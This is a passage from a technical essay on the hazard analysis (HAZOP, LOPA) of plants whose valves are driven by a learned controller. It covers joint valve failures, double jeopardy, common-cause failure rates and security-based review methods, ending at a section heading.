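Fixed rules limit what the controller can do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed in place, and operators can switch back to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the case, said that the model "was never the only safety barrier". In Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI’s use in chemical plant operations*, Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa says staff still have to monitor the process from the control room, as they do with PID.

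All of this comes from companies with an interest in the result. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, which reports a talk at a Yokogawa conference, and Kanokogi is one of the algorithm's inventors. The conference would be much less likely to feature a trial that went badly. The main facts are still believable, since a plant would be unlikely to keep a troublesome controller for four years, but the claim of "no model-related problems" depends on what the company counted as a problem.

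The case also isn't quite a test of a neural controller, because Yokogawa's algorithm uses kernel functions and, according to Kanokogi, needs only about 30 practice runs, far fewer than most neural policies. The clean record is also a result of the controller and its fixed limits working together. The column would have run just as well if the limits had occasionally blocked a bad move, and Control Global doesn't report how many they blocked.

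For rare failures, the four years count for less than they seem to. If dangerous failures occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{T} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75 \text{ per year}$$

as the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but supporting the 0.1 per year that analysts assume for an ordinary loop would take 30 years without a failure, or three years on ten similar columns. The record is strong evidence that a learned controller can handle everyday disturbances on two valves. A combination of faults that arises once in 50 years, such as a stuck level transmitter during a sudden change of feed, has most likely not arisen on this column at all.

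## Does the range of each valve contain the worst case?

The any-output assumption covers combinations of faults that have not appeared in any plant record or test. But if the worksheet has a separate row for each valve, the team could still miss the combined effect of several valve positions, as with the outlet and steam valves of the toy network.

### One valve or all of them

For a controller with several outputs, the any-output assumption can mean two things. In the single reading, one output can take any value in its range while the rest of the plant stays normal. In the joint reading, all the outputs can take any value in their ranges at once.

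A team that follows the usual rule on double jeopardy will adopt the single reading. *Toward HaZOP 4.0 approach for managing the complexities of the hazard* (2020) claims that almost all major accidents have involved multiple failures or domino effects, so the rule may be a harmful simplification. *Combining Qualitative and Quantitative Reasoning to support Hazard Identification by Computer* (McCoy, 1999) describes AutoHAZID, a program that imitates a HAZOP and follows the same rule.

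The two readings give very different numbers of cases. Suppose each output can be normal, high, low or frozen, where "high" and "low" refer to the output itself. With $n$ outputs, there are $3n$ ways for exactly one to fail and $4^n - 1$ ways for at least one to fail.

| Outputs | One fails | Any combination fails | Every valve fully open or fully shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 4 |
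| 3 | 9 | 63 | 8 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,048,575 | 1,024 |

The last column leaves out normal and frozen outputs. It is much smaller than the column before it, and under certain conditions it contains every case a team needs.

### A drum with two valves

For example, a drum might have 10 cubic metres of free space. Feed enters at 20 cubic metres an hour through a valve that can pass 30, and liquid leaves through a draw valve at 20. One controller moves both valves. A trip stops the feed when 2 cubic metres of space remain.

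| What goes wrong | Drum gains (m³ per hour) | Time until full | Time for the trip to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed valve opens fully | 10 | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Draw valve shuts | 20 | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Both | 30 | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |

All three cases end with an overfilled drum, so a team using the single reading would still record the right consequence, but it would get the time and the flow wrong. If an operator needs 25 minutes to find the fault and stop the feed, both single failures leave enough time, but in the joint case the drum overflows five minutes before the operator finishes. A relief valve that can pass 20 cubic metres an hour is also too small for a flow of 30.

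The earlier proof for one valve also works for two if the team uses the largest possible feed. Whatever the controller does with the two valves, the drum gains at most $30t$ cubic metres in $t$ hours, so the trip always has at least four minutes to act.

The table assumes that the draw stays at 20 when the feed rises. If a separate level controller moved the draw valve, it would open the valve further as the level rose and might prevent the overflow. So "the rest stays normal" can mean that the other valves stay still or that their controllers keep working, and a team should say which. When one network controls both valves, the team can't count on the draw valve opening to compensate, because the network that should open it has gone wrong.

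A controller that is working correctly can also do harm. McCoy gives the example of a tank of volatile liquid, such as hexane, under a blanket of nitrogen that prevents a flammable mixture. If the vent valve fails open, the pressure falls, and the nitrogen supply valve opens, as it should, to restore it. This single ordinary fault leaves both valves open, so nitrogen flows through the tank as fast as they allow, carrying off hexane vapour and chilling the remaining liquid.

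### When neither end is the worst

In the drum, the worst case has each valve at one end of its travel. This isn't true of every hazard. Consider a process that mixes methane with 100 units of air, where the fuel valve can pass anything from 0 to 40 units. Methane burns in air at concentrations of about 5 to 15%. For a fuel flow $F$, the concentration is

$$\frac{F}{F + 100}.$$

The fuel concentration is 0% with the valve shut and 29% with it fully open, and neither mixture can burn. But at a fuel flow of 10 units the concentration is 9%, near the middle of the flammable range. Any flow between about 5.3 and 17.6 units produces a flammable mixture. If flow is proportional to opening, that is almost a third of the valve's travel.

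If the process normally runs at 30 units, or 23% methane, then "high", "low" and "frozen" all leave a mixture that can't burn once the valve has stopped moving. The dangerous failure is a valve that closes most of the way and stays there. A neural controller could cause this with a poor output, but so could an ordinary flow loop whose transmitter read three times the true flow. An experienced team would probably notice the problem anyway, because the mixture has to pass through the flammable range whenever the valve shuts.

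A second valve makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose the controller can also set the air flow anywhere from 0 to 200 units. The two valves can then be fully open or fully shut in four combinations. With both shut there is no flow, and with only one open there is pure air or pure methane. With both fully open, the mixture is 40 parts methane in 240, or 16.7%, which is just too rich to burn. A team could check all four combinations, find no flammable mixture, and miss the flammable range, where the air flow is between about 6 and 19 times the fuel flow.

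Studies that add simulation to HAZOP have found real processes with dangerous intermediate settings. Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2019), in *Use of LOPA and HAZOP Concepts for Complex Automated Hazard Identification*, simulated a reactor that makes propylene glycol from propylene oxide and water. The reaction gives off heat, and a controller adjusts the cooling water to hold the reactor at 86 °C. Above 97 °C, much of the mixture would evaporate. They changed the feed of propylene oxide and rated the results:

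| Change in feed | Result | Impact, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| +30% | No serious consequence | 1 |
| +66% | Reactor reaches the safety limit | 1 |
| +120% | Short-lived temperature swings | 3 |
| −17% | Lasting temperature swings and overpressure | 4 |

The smallest change had the worst result. Most people would expect less of a reactive feed to be safer, and with none at all there would be nothing to react. The trouble came from a combination. The feed was slightly low, the controller changed the cooling in response, and the two together took the reactor into a region where its temperature would not settle. (Part of the danger here is the swinging itself, which depends on timing as well as on position.)

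Danko and colleagues could explain this because they had mapped the reactor's behaviour with feed flow on one axis and cooling flow on the other. Only two of the map's six regions are stable, and only one of those gives a worthwhile yield. Such a map suits a controller with two outputs much better than separate rows for feed and cooling do. This map comes from a model of one reactor with one PI controller (PID without the derivative term), so it doesn't show how common such regions are.

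Some simulations support the usual practice of looking at the extremes. Janošovský, Labovský and Jelemenský (2016), in *Automated Model-based HAZOP Study in Process Hazard Analysis*, varied the feed temperature of an ammonia reactor from 30% below its normal 250 °C to 30% above. At about 18% below, or 205 °C, the reaction went out and ammonia production fell by 99.5%. The threshold was sharp, but the reaction stayed out at lower temperatures, so a team that considered only the coldest feed would have found the same consequence. The simulation also shows how small a deviation is enough to cause it. *Combining HAZOP with dynamic simulation* likewise uses models to find how large a deviation must be before it can cause a serious accident. The size needed affects the frequency, since small errors are usually more common than large ones.

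### Reflux and boilup

A distillation column shows how much the effect of one valve can depend on another. Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, modelled a column that separates an equal mixture of a light and a heavy component. The top product is 99% light component and the bottom product contains 1%. The controller adjusts the reflux $L$, which is condensed liquid that goes back into the top, and the boilup $V$, which is vapour that the reboiler sends up from the bottom. In the steady state, small changes in these flows change the fraction of light component in the top product, $y_D$, and in the bottom product, $x_B$, as follows:

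$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta y_D \\ \Delta x_B \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.878 & -0.864 \\ 1.082 & -1.096 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \Delta L \\ \Delta V \end{pmatrix}$$

Here are the results when each flow changes by 0.4% of the feed rate:

| Change | Light component in top product | Light component in bottom product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.00% | 1.00% |
| Reflux up | 99.35% | 1.43% |
| Boilup down | 99.35% | 1.44% |
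| Reflux up, boilup down | 99.70% | 1.87% |
| Reflux up, boilup up | 99.01% | 0.99% |

Opposite moves have twice the effect of either move alone. They send less liquid out of the top and more out of the bottom, so some of the light component has to leave with the bottom product. Equal moves leave the product flows unchanged and hardly change the products, but they make more vapour and liquid circulate inside the column.

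If the circulation rises far enough, the column floods, meaning liquid builds up inside it instead of running down. *Deviation propagation analysis along a cumene process by using dynamic simulations* (Murillo, Berdouzi and colleagues, 2018) attributes flooding to too much vapour and liquid, and reports that designers usually keep the vapour below 80% of the speed at which flooding starts. A column running right at this limit floods when the vapour flow rises by a quarter. A worksheet row for "boilup fails high" would probably mention both flooding and off-specification product. The team might then count on a product analysis to reveal the fault, but the analysis may show almost nothing if the reflux rises by the same amount as the boilup.

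The same cancellation causes trouble even when the controller is working properly. To make the top product 0.1 percentage points purer without changing the bottom product, the controller must raise the reflux by 4.0% of the feed rate and the boilup by 3.9%, two large changes whose effects nearly cancel. Skogestad and colleagues simulated a controller that did this, but with the reflux change 20% larger than commanded and the boilup change 20% smaller. Both products moved by about six times the requested change before settling. With two separate single-loop controllers, the same errors made little difference, though the column responded very slowly to some changes.

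So even "one valve is wrong and the other is normal" describes a different event under multivariable control. The second valve may be working normally but far from its usual position, because the controller moved it to balance the first. This applies to any controller that coordinates the two flows, whether an MPC or a neural network.

The numbers hold only for small changes. Skogestad and colleagues call the model "very crude", and it doesn't cap purity at 100%. If the reflux rises by 1% of the feed rate and the boilup falls by the same amount, the model calculates a top product purity of 100.7%. It shows that the two valves interact strongly, but it can't be used to find what happens when either one opens fully.

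Murillo and colleagues used a much more detailed model. It simulates a plant that makes cumene from benzene and propene in a reactor followed by three distillation columns. They changed one thing at a time. A 15% rise in the propene feed raised the pressure in the last column by 0.34 bar, too little to open its relief valve. They conclude that the rise would not cause an accident by itself but might contribute to one if something else failed, such as a column's temperature control. They did not simulate that combination. With conventional loops, a HAZOP team would probably dismiss the combination because it requires two independent failures. If one network set both the propene feed and the steam to the column, a single wrong reading could cause both.

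### When fully open and fully shut are enough

A team can't review every position of every valve, so it needs to know when the ends of the ranges are enough. Let $H(u_1, \dots, u_n)$ measure how bad the result is when the valves stay at positions $u_1$ to $u_n$. The worst case always has every valve at one end or the other if, with the other valves held still, moving any one valve from shut to open only ever makes $H$ worse or only ever makes it better. (A valve that makes no difference is also fine.)

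To prove this, we start from any combination of positions and move each valve in turn to whichever end does not improve matters. The final combination has every valve fully open or fully shut, and it is at least as bad as the first. So a team only has to examine the $2^n$ combinations in the last column of the first table, which are the corners of the range. A frozen valve needs no separate case, because its position is between the ends.

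The drum meets this condition because more feed always fills it faster and more draw always fills it more slowly. The methane mixture and the propylene glycol reactor do not meet it. As the fuel valve opens, the methane mixture becomes flammable and then too rich to burn.

The team has to examine all the corners because the harmful direction for one valve may depend on the position of another. On the distillation column, with $H$ as the change in the top product, lowering the boilup increases the harm if the reflux is high and reduces it if the reflux is low. Two of the four corners are therefore bad and two are nearly harmless. A team that checked each valve separately and then combined the directions that looked worst could easily choose a nearly harmless pair.

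The work is much lighter when each hazard has a fixed harmful direction for each valve. The worst case for overfilling a drum is feed open and draw shut, and the worst case for emptying it is the opposite, so two rows cover a drum that has 15 combinations of failures. On a larger unit, the team can likewise take each hazard in turn and set every valve that affects it to the worst position, instead of listing what each valve might do. A unit with ten valves and a dozen hazards might then need about a dozen rows. This seems to me the best argument for the joint reading.

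Finding the worst case at one end of a valve's range depends on knowing the direction of each effect, which HAZOP reasoning tends to take for granted. AutoHAZID represents the plant as a network of influences, most of them marked plus or minus to show whether more of one thing means more or less of another. McCoy had to add extra codes for effects that work in only one direction, such as a pump that overheats when its flow is too low but is unaffected when its flow is high. The worst case for those effects is still at one end of the range. A plus or a minus can't describe a mixture that is dangerous only in the middle of the range, because the danger rises and then falls.

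The harmful direction can also be hard to guess, and it can differ between columns of the same plant. In the simulations by Murillo and colleagues, cutting the propene feed by 15% temporarily flooded six stages of the first column, compared with one stage for a 5% cut. With less propene, more benzene went unreacted and reached the column. In the third column, raising the same feed caused the flooding.

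De Azevedo, de Souza and Pinto (2022), in *Process Hazard Analysis Based on Modeling and Simulation Tools*, compared two HAZOP teams' judgements with simulations of failures in a propylene polymerization reactor. Where the results differed significantly, the teams had been unsure and recommended a simulation in 60% of cases. In the other 40%, they did not ask for one, though it would have changed their answer.

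### Limits on the outputs, and what they cost

The joint reading covers every static error, which is any set of wrong positions the valves could take and hold. Engineers can also narrow the range. If a mechanical stop limits the drum's feed valve to 25 cubic metres an hour, the drum fills in 24 minutes in the worst case instead of 20. For the methane, a stop that keeps the fuel above 20 units would hold the mixture above 16% while the air stays at 100. The stop would fail if the controller could also raise the air to 200, because the mixture would then be 9% methane. An independent trip on the ratio of the two flows would work for any pair of valve positions, if it acts quickly enough.

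Limits on how fast the valves can move give the trip more time, if they are outside the network's control.

Simulation can search the middle of each valve's range when there are only a few valves. Testing 11 positions for each of two valves takes 121 runs, which one computer finishes in ten hours at the earlier speed of about five minutes a run. Three valves take 1,331 runs, or between four and five days. With ten valves, even the 1,048,575 combinations of the four failure states would take one computer nearly ten years, or a hundred computers about five weeks, and would include only one frozen position for each valve.

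No team could review so many cases in a meeting, because at five minutes each they would take about 87,000 hours. Pasman and Rogers recommend limiting HAZOP sessions to half a day because the work is tiring, and at four hours each the review would need nearly 22,000 sessions. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) warns of the same "combinatorial explosion" when a team considers too many deviations. Starting from hazards avoids most of this work, but only for hazards that the team has already thought of.

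The protective equipment can be expensive too. Murillo and colleagues sized each column's relief valve for a total loss of cooling in its condenser, because this raises the pressure most. In an invented example, the reboiler normally produces 100 units of vapour, but its steam valve can pass enough steam to produce 150. If only the cooling fails, the relief valve has to pass 100 units. If the controller can shut off the cooling and open the steam valve at the same time, the relief valve has to pass 150. If the controller does this to all three columns at once, their relief valves may open together and overload a flare that was big enough for any one of them.

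On an existing plant, the company might have to replace the pipes and the flare as well as the relief valves to protect against a combination of valve positions that may never occur. Fitting a stop on the steam valve or leaving the cooling under a separate controller would often be cheaper. Before paying for any of these, the company will want to know whether the combination is a credible single failure or double jeopardy.

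## Do several wrong outputs count as one failure?

HAZOP teams usually leave out double jeopardy, meaning two independent failures at the same time, so most would skip a case where two valves go wrong for unrelated reasons. If one controller sends both valves to the wrong positions, the two errors have a single cause, and the usual reason for skipping the case doesn't apply.

### The rule and its misuse

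The term "double jeopardy" comes from American law, which forbids trying a person twice for the same offence. Inspektor's *Przeoczone zagrożenie* (2025), an article in the bulletin of the Polish technical inspectorate, reports its use in process safety papers from the 1990s. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, defined it in 2014 as two independent initiating events, or other revealed failures, that occur at the same time.

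The Process Improvement Institute, an American consultancy, explains the reason for the rule with the example of a reactor that receives too much catalyst while its agitator has failed. If the plant has enough safeguards against each problem alone, it very likely has enough for the rare occasions when both happen, and the team saves a lot of time by not discussing every pair of problems.

This reasoning works when the combination is only a rarer route to the same accident, but not when it is worse than either failure alone. Primatech's *Multiple Failures in PHA* gives the example of two distillation columns that share an overhead system. The system can take the extra liquid if the level controller on one column fails, but may not be able to if both controllers fail. A team that looked at each failure separately might reasonably decide that neither needed more protection.

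Many teams also apply the double jeopardy rule to cases it was never meant for. If a pressure loop fails and the relief valve then sticks, the loop is the cause and the relief valve is a safeguard. This is an ordinary HAZOP scenario, because the team is supposed to work out the consequence as if every safeguard had failed. Hume (2024), in *HAZOP Challenges Explained*, says that treating a failed safeguard as a second cause is probably the most common misconception about double jeopardy. His example of true double jeopardy is a heat exchanger tube that ruptures just as the instrument air fails. H2tools, a hydrogen safety website, describes a plant where teams had for years discarded scenarios with several failures, and no auditor or government inspector had objected.

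The Process Improvement Institute also argues against a blanket rule for true double jeopardy. Its main example is the 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia. During a start-up, an overly concentrated feed reached a vessel called the residue treater, which staff had not filled with solvent beforehand. The two mistakes had separate causes. Someone had also left a temperature interlock in bypass. The relief valve was too small for the runaway reaction because its designers had not considered both mistakes together.

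The Institute adds that nobody had done a HAZOP of the start-up procedure. This weakens the example, because a review of the procedure might have found the danger even with the usual rule in place. The Institute's argument about independence is stronger. It estimates that fatigue makes human error 20 times as likely, so when a whole shift is tired, two errors together become 400 times as likely. If each mistake normally happens in one start-up in 100, fatigue raises the chance of both from one start-up in 10,000 to one in 25. The Institute gives no source for the factor of 20, but even a factor of five would make the pair 25 times as likely.

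The Institute's own teams therefore don't search for double jeopardy, but they discuss any combination that someone in the room finds credible. The Institute reasons that a person who raises a strange combination has probably seen it happen. That is sensible for pumps and hand valves, but it helps less with a neural controller, since no operator in the room is likely to have seen one fail.

### Faults that are already there

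American Petroleum Institute (API) Standard 521, which engineers use to size relief valves, has a more formal version of the rule. Causes of overpressure count as unrelated if "no process or mechanical or electrical linkages exist among them", or if enough time separates them. The designer does not have to size the valve for unrelated causes that coincide, but may choose to consider them where the consequences are severe. A fire around a heat exchanger and a ruptured tube inside it are unrelated causes, known as double jeopardy. If the fire also burns through the instrument air supply, the fire and the loss of air count as a single event.

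Flower and Wills, in *Seven Deadly Sins*, regard this as one of the most dangerous statements in the standard because engineers easily use it to dismiss cases they should keep. The paper describes an overpressure that requires both a high liquid level and a failed level switch. Engineers have called this double jeopardy, but the switch might have failed the day after its last test without anyone knowing. Flower and Wills advise designers to ask how the control room would find out about a failure, and to assume the device has already failed if it couldn't.

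API 521 calls these latent failures, and under the 2014 edition the designer should normally treat them as existing conditions, not as causes. The standard's example is a check valve that no longer stops reverse flow, a fault nobody notices until a pump stops.

A learned controller's mistakes fit this description well. The toy network, for example, wrongly opens the steam valve when the level is low and the temperature is high. It has had this flaw since training, and nobody in the control room can see it. When a change of feed eventually produces those readings, the upset and the controller's error count as one failure, because the flaw was already there, like the stuck check valve, and only the upset is new. The rule in API 521 is about hardware and may not have been meant for software, but the same reasoning applies.

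### How often two failures coincide

Inspektor's article addresses nearly the same question with the example of a vessel designed for 1 MPa that receives gas from two sources at 5 and 6 MPa, each through a pressure-reducing device. If the two devices are independent and an alarm reveals the first failure, the designer can size the relief valve for one source. In a second version, one pressure controller drives both valves, so a single failure opens both and the relief valve has to pass the flow from both sources.

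The frequencies differ as much as the flows. Suppose each of two independent loops fails $\lambda$ times a year, and each failure lasts a time $\tau$ before someone notices and corrects it. At any moment, the chance that a given loop is in its failed state is about $\lambda\tau$. The other loop fails during that time at a rate of $\lambda \times \lambda\tau$, and since either can fail first, the two coincide at a rate of

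$$2\lambda^2\tau = 2 \times 0.1^2 \times \frac{1}{52} \approx 0.0004 \text{ per year}$$

if each fails 0.1 times a year and stays unnoticed for a week. That is once in about 2,600 years. If one controller drives both valves and goes wrong 0.1 times a year, the joint event may happen once in ten years, or about 260 times as often.

The result depends heavily on how long a failure lasts:

| Each failure lasts | Two independent failures coincide | One controller at 0.1 a year is more frequent by a factor of |
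|---|---|---|
| Four hours | Once in 110,000 years | 11,000 |
| One week | Once in 2,600 years | 260 |
| One month | Once in 600 years | 60 |
| Until an annual test (half a year on average) | Once in 100 years | 10 |

The first row uses the four hours that Inspektor's article allows for making a failed device safe. The Process Improvement Institute estimates the chance of simultaneous equipment failures at about one in 10,000 a year, which corresponds to failures that last about two days.

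The Polish article also does the calculation without a duration, multiplying 0.1 per year by 0.1 per year to get 0.01 per year. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, warn against this because the product of two frequencies has units of "per year squared". The first book on LOPA had Bridges and Dowell as its principal authors. The figure of 0.01 per year happens to be right for the last row of the table, where only an annual test reveals the failures.

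The gap is much wider for three valves. Three independent week-long failures coincide about once in 900,000 years, while the controller that drives all three valves still goes wrong once in ten years.

Not every controller failure will send both valves the harmful way. If only one in ten does, the joint event happens 0.01 times a year, which is still 26 times as often as the coincidence. The two would be equally rare only if the controller failed in the harmful way once in 2,600 years.

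The calculation also shows that the rule is less safe than it seems. Nigel Hyatt, whose 2003 handbook Inspektor quotes, pointed out that any particular combination of failures is rare, but that some combination is fairly likely. A site with 200 loops has 19,900 pairs. At 0.0004 a year each, about eight pairs would fail together every year. The true number is probably smaller, since 0.1 failures a year is a pessimistic figure and most of the pairs would have nothing to do with each other. A team can't list every pair, which is a good practical reason for the rule, but it doesn't mean that coincident failures never happen.

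### One fault that moved every valve

The ICI microprocessor in Kletz's newsletter, available from IChemE, is an early example of a shared fault. It should have switched off all its output signals when a power failure lasted more than 20 seconds. Instead, it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps, which upset the process. The company changed the design.

A team that gave each valve its own row would have had to combine all the rows to describe this event, and would have dismissed the combination long before reaching the last valve. If the team had included a row for the power failure, it would probably have written that the outputs switch off, because that was the specification. Kletz classed the incident as a hardware fault, so it did not involve learning or even a programming mistake. He does not say how many valves there were or how dangerous the result could have been. The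 incident proves that one fault can drive every output to the same end of its range, but it does not show how often this happens.

People can also cause shared faults. In Primatech's example of the two columns, a control engineer might enter the wrong setpoint for both level controllers. Making each controller more reliable would not prevent this, and the double failure would be about as likely as a single one.

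HAZOP teams already have a way to record such events. If two pumps run on the same electricity supply, the Process Improvement Institute has the team write "local power loss" as the cause and both pumps stopping as its effect. This doesn't count as double jeopardy. A team could likewise use one row for a neural controller, with the controller's failure as the cause and all its valves in the wrong position as the effect. A network's outputs have more in common than the two pumps do, because they depend on the same readings and usually on the same internal calculations.

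The Institute's other example is aircraft maintenance. A mechanic who worked on several engines of the same aircraft on the same day could repeat a mistake on each, and engines then failed within minutes of each other. American regulators made airlines stagger the work. A company that updates similar learned controllers on several columns in one night faces the same risk, and could also stagger the updates.

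### Sharing a control system in LOPA

LOPA has its own form of the problem, because many control loops run in one computer, which analysts call the logic solver. If a loop in that computer starts an accident, the analyst has to decide whether another loop in the same computer can count as a safeguard. The Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs* summarises two answers from the first LOPA book. (IPLs are independent protection layers, the safeguards that LOPA credits.)

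Under Approach A, the analyst assumes that the failure of one loop disables every loop in the same logic solver, and so gives none of them credit. Beedle treated the alarm and the pressure loop on his vessel this way.

Under Approach B, the analyst may credit another loop, because a failed loop usually has a bad sensor or valve while the computer still works. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* (2024) puts this at 99 out of 100 loop failures. The other loop needs its own sensor and valve, and normally its own input and output cards, since the cards fail more often than the logic solver. The company must also have good failure data and control who can change the program. The analyst may credit only one other loop if a BPCS failure starts the accident, and at most two loops if something else starts it.

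Specialists disagree about how much the loops may share. In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal reads IEC 61511 as allowing a shared central processor, but he wants everything else separate. Bridges and colleagues cite the same standard but require separate processor cards too, so the loops may share only the backplane, the board the cards plug into.

Marszal bases his view on fault trees, and simple numbers show how the argument works. Suppose each of two protective loops fails on one demand in ten, and the shared processor is to blame for one in a hundred of those failures. The chance that both loops fail is then

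$$0.001 + 0.099^2 \approx 0.011,$$

or about one demand in 90. That is close to the one in 100 that two fully independent loops would give. With three loops, the result is $0.001 + 0.099^3 \approx 0.002$, or one in 500 instead of one in 1,000, because the processor now accounts for half of the total. Marszal likewise finds that two loops can reach a risk reduction of 100, but that a shared processor keeps three from reaching 1,000.

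Suppose that both loops are outputs of one neural network, and that the network causes half of their failures. The chance that both fail becomes $0.05 + 0.05^2 \approx 0.053$, or one demand in 19, so the second loop adds very little protection. The half is an invented figure, but the 99 in 100 can't replace it, because that figure covers logic solvers that stop working, not networks that calculate a bad output on a healthy processor.

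This suggests using Approach A for everything the network controls. Approach B could still apply to an ordinary interlock in the same BPCS if it has its own sensor and a valve that the network cannot move. Marszal's example of a BPCS safeguard comes from a fired heater, where liquid flows through tubes in a furnace. If the flow drops, the BPCS cuts the fuel to a minimum flame so the tubes don't overheat. Marszal doubts that this safeguard deserves credit when the flow controller has failed, because both use the same flow sensor. If one network set both the liquid flow and the fuel, it would also share the fuel valve with the safeguard. The safeguard would still be worth having, but the analyst could not credit it.

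A backup controller doesn't solve this. According to Marszal, the backup in an ordinary control system takes over only when the system detects a fault in the primary. The system can't detect a plausible but wrong valve position as a fault.

### Can instrument history supply the rate?

All these calculations use 0.1 failures a year for the controller, a figure that analysts chose for loops with one sensor and one valve. The Process Improvement Institute says that, under LOPA's rules, a BPCS loop includes all the equipment from the pressure taps to the valve. By that rule, the loop for a network with twenty sensors and three valves would include all of those sensors and valves.

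A rough estimate is possible with the shares in the French accident database. Applied to the 0.1, they give 0.042 failures a year for each sensor, 0.05 for each valve and 0.008 for the processing. Twenty sensors, three valves and one processor then give

$$20 \times 0.042 + 3 \times 0.05 + 0.008 \approx 1 \text{ per year.}$$

This is ten times the usual figure, and about 85% of it comes from the sensors and the processor, which affect all three valves. It is an upper estimate for the hardware, because some readings may hardly affect the network's output and range checks will catch the most obvious sensor faults.

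The estimate still leaves out the network's own mistakes, and instrument failure records can't show how often those will happen. Engineers can count failures across thousands of similar transmitters and expect roughly the same rate from the next one. A network with fixed weights goes wrong whenever the readings enter a region where it learned a bad response, so its failure rate depends on how often that happens in this plant. The same network might go wrong twice a week on one column and never on another with a steadier feed.

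Such errors are also unlikely to be independent of other problems in the plant. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a heated water pipe in Houston that loses its power supply about once a year. It freezes there for about one week in 52, so an analyst might calculate 0.02 frozen pipes a year. But if freezing weather causes the power cuts, the pipe could freeze every year. A neural controller is most likely to make mistakes in unusual conditions, when correct control matters most. An analyst who multiplied the chance of an upset by the controller's error rate on ordinary days would be wrongly treating the two as independent, as in the pipe calculation.

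Bridges and colleagues insist that a site claiming a better rate than the published one must defend it statistically and in writing. They find that sites often base such claims on only 20 years of operation and leave out failures that someone corrected before they did harm. A company with a learned controller has far less history. If it retrains the network every night, a year of good operation may cover hundreds of different networks, none of which ran for more than a few days.

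They also warn that most figures in LOPA could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. An error that large would change the factor of 260 but not the conclusion. The joint event is 2,600 times as frequent as the coincidence if the loops and the shared controller each fail 0.01 times a year, and 26 times as frequent if each fails once a year.

Very small calculated risks are the least trustworthy. American regulators required designers of nuclear power stations to show that a core would melt no more than once in a million years per reactor, and their calculations did. Bridges and colleagues count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, which is over 500 times the calculated rate. They conclude that a calculated risk below one in 10,000 a year is meaningless, because errors by the same operators and maintenance staff will outweigh everything else. By that standard, a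 calculated coincidence rate of once in 110,000 years is too low to rely on, even for two ordinary loops.

### Reviews that assume an attacker

Security specialists had to stop assuming a single failure, because an attacker who takes over a plant's computers can move several valves and silence the alarms at the same time. Their methods don't depend on why the outputs are wrong, so a team with a neural controller can borrow from them.

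*Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) describes the simplest one, SPR. For each scenario in a finished HAZOP, the analyst asks whether an attacker could bring about the cause through the control system and, if so, whether the attacker could also disable every safeguard. An attacker can't disable a relief valve or a mechanical overspeed trip this way, so one such device clears the scenario. Without one, the company either sets a security requirement that matches the severity of the accident or adds a safeguard that no computer can affect. In Marszal's example of a runaway reaction, the added safeguard is a simple analogue copy of the temperature trip.

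The review is quick because the HAZOP team has already done most of the work. It drops the assumption that safeguards fail independently but keeps the HAZOP's list of causes. If the team excluded two valves moving together as double jeopardy, the analyst has no row to examine. If the team worked out the consequence for one valve when two would have been worse, the review keeps the less severe consequence. Marszal writes that a HAZOP analyses "virtually any process deviation that can be conceived", but this overstates the method's coverage because HAZOPs commonly exclude pairs of causes.

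*A Systematic Methodology for the Identification of Major Accidents* (Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues, University of Bologna, 2020) starts from the accident instead. It presents a method called PHAROS, which it describes as a reverse HAZOP. The team using it divides the plant into nodes and lists the valves, pumps and compressors in each node that the control and shutdown systems can operate. A valve on a pipe between two nodes goes on both lists. For each node, the team chooses the accidents that matter, such as a release of flammable gas, and works out which physical mechanisms could cause them. It then looks for the smallest set of outputs that would produce each mechanism and checks which safeguards would still work.

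In a case study of an oil and gas plant, two of the three mechanisms required two components to move together. A worksheet with one valve failure in each row would have missed these two mechanisms unless the team had named a shared cause. According to the study, designers don't normally size relief valves for such combinations, and some valves may need a new calculation.

The group later extended the approach to production stoppages and called the extension POROS. Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues (2021), in *Outage and asset damage triggered by malicious manipulation of the control system*, warn that a security team should not simply reuse the worst cases from an earlier safety study, because that study may have dismissed some combinations as unlikely. The first versions were slow on large plants and sometimes missed effects that spread beyond the node where they began. Iaiani, Tugnoli and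 Cozzani (2023), in *Process hazard and operability analysis of BPCS and SIS malicious manipulations*, combined the two methods in POROS 2.0, which traces effects from node to node and lets the team drop scenarios that are minor or not very credible.

A team using these methods for a neural controller would need to change two things. Both methods assume that the attacker may also control the shutdown system, which is too pessimistic for a network with no connection to it. The credibility score in POROS 2.0 is too optimistic. It depends on how much an attacker must know about the plant and how complicated the manipulation is, so a scenario with many simultaneous moves looks less credible. But a network sets all its outputs at every step, so setting ten valves wrongly is no more complicated than setting one.

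With those changes, the team can count failures fairly directly from the smallest sets. If one network controls every valve in a set, the team should record the combination as a single failure. If another controller has one of the valves, the accident requires a second failure, unless the two controllers share a transmitter or something else that could make both go wrong. The designer can therefore reduce the risk cheaply by dividing the valves so that no network controls a complete set. If the cooling on a column has a separate loop with its own sensors, high steam flow and lost cooling again happen together only by coincidence, about 0.0004 times a year if someone finds each failure within a week.

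## Oscillation, instability and action in the wrong direction

Giving the cooling its own controller stops one bad calculation from moving both valves, but the two controllers can still disturb each other. Loops that work well alone can oscillate together even though nothing has failed. "Fails high", "fails low" and "frozen" all describe a valve that has stopped moving, so a team also has to ask whether a valve that keeps moving, or moves the wrong way, could do more harm.

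### How a loop starts to cycle

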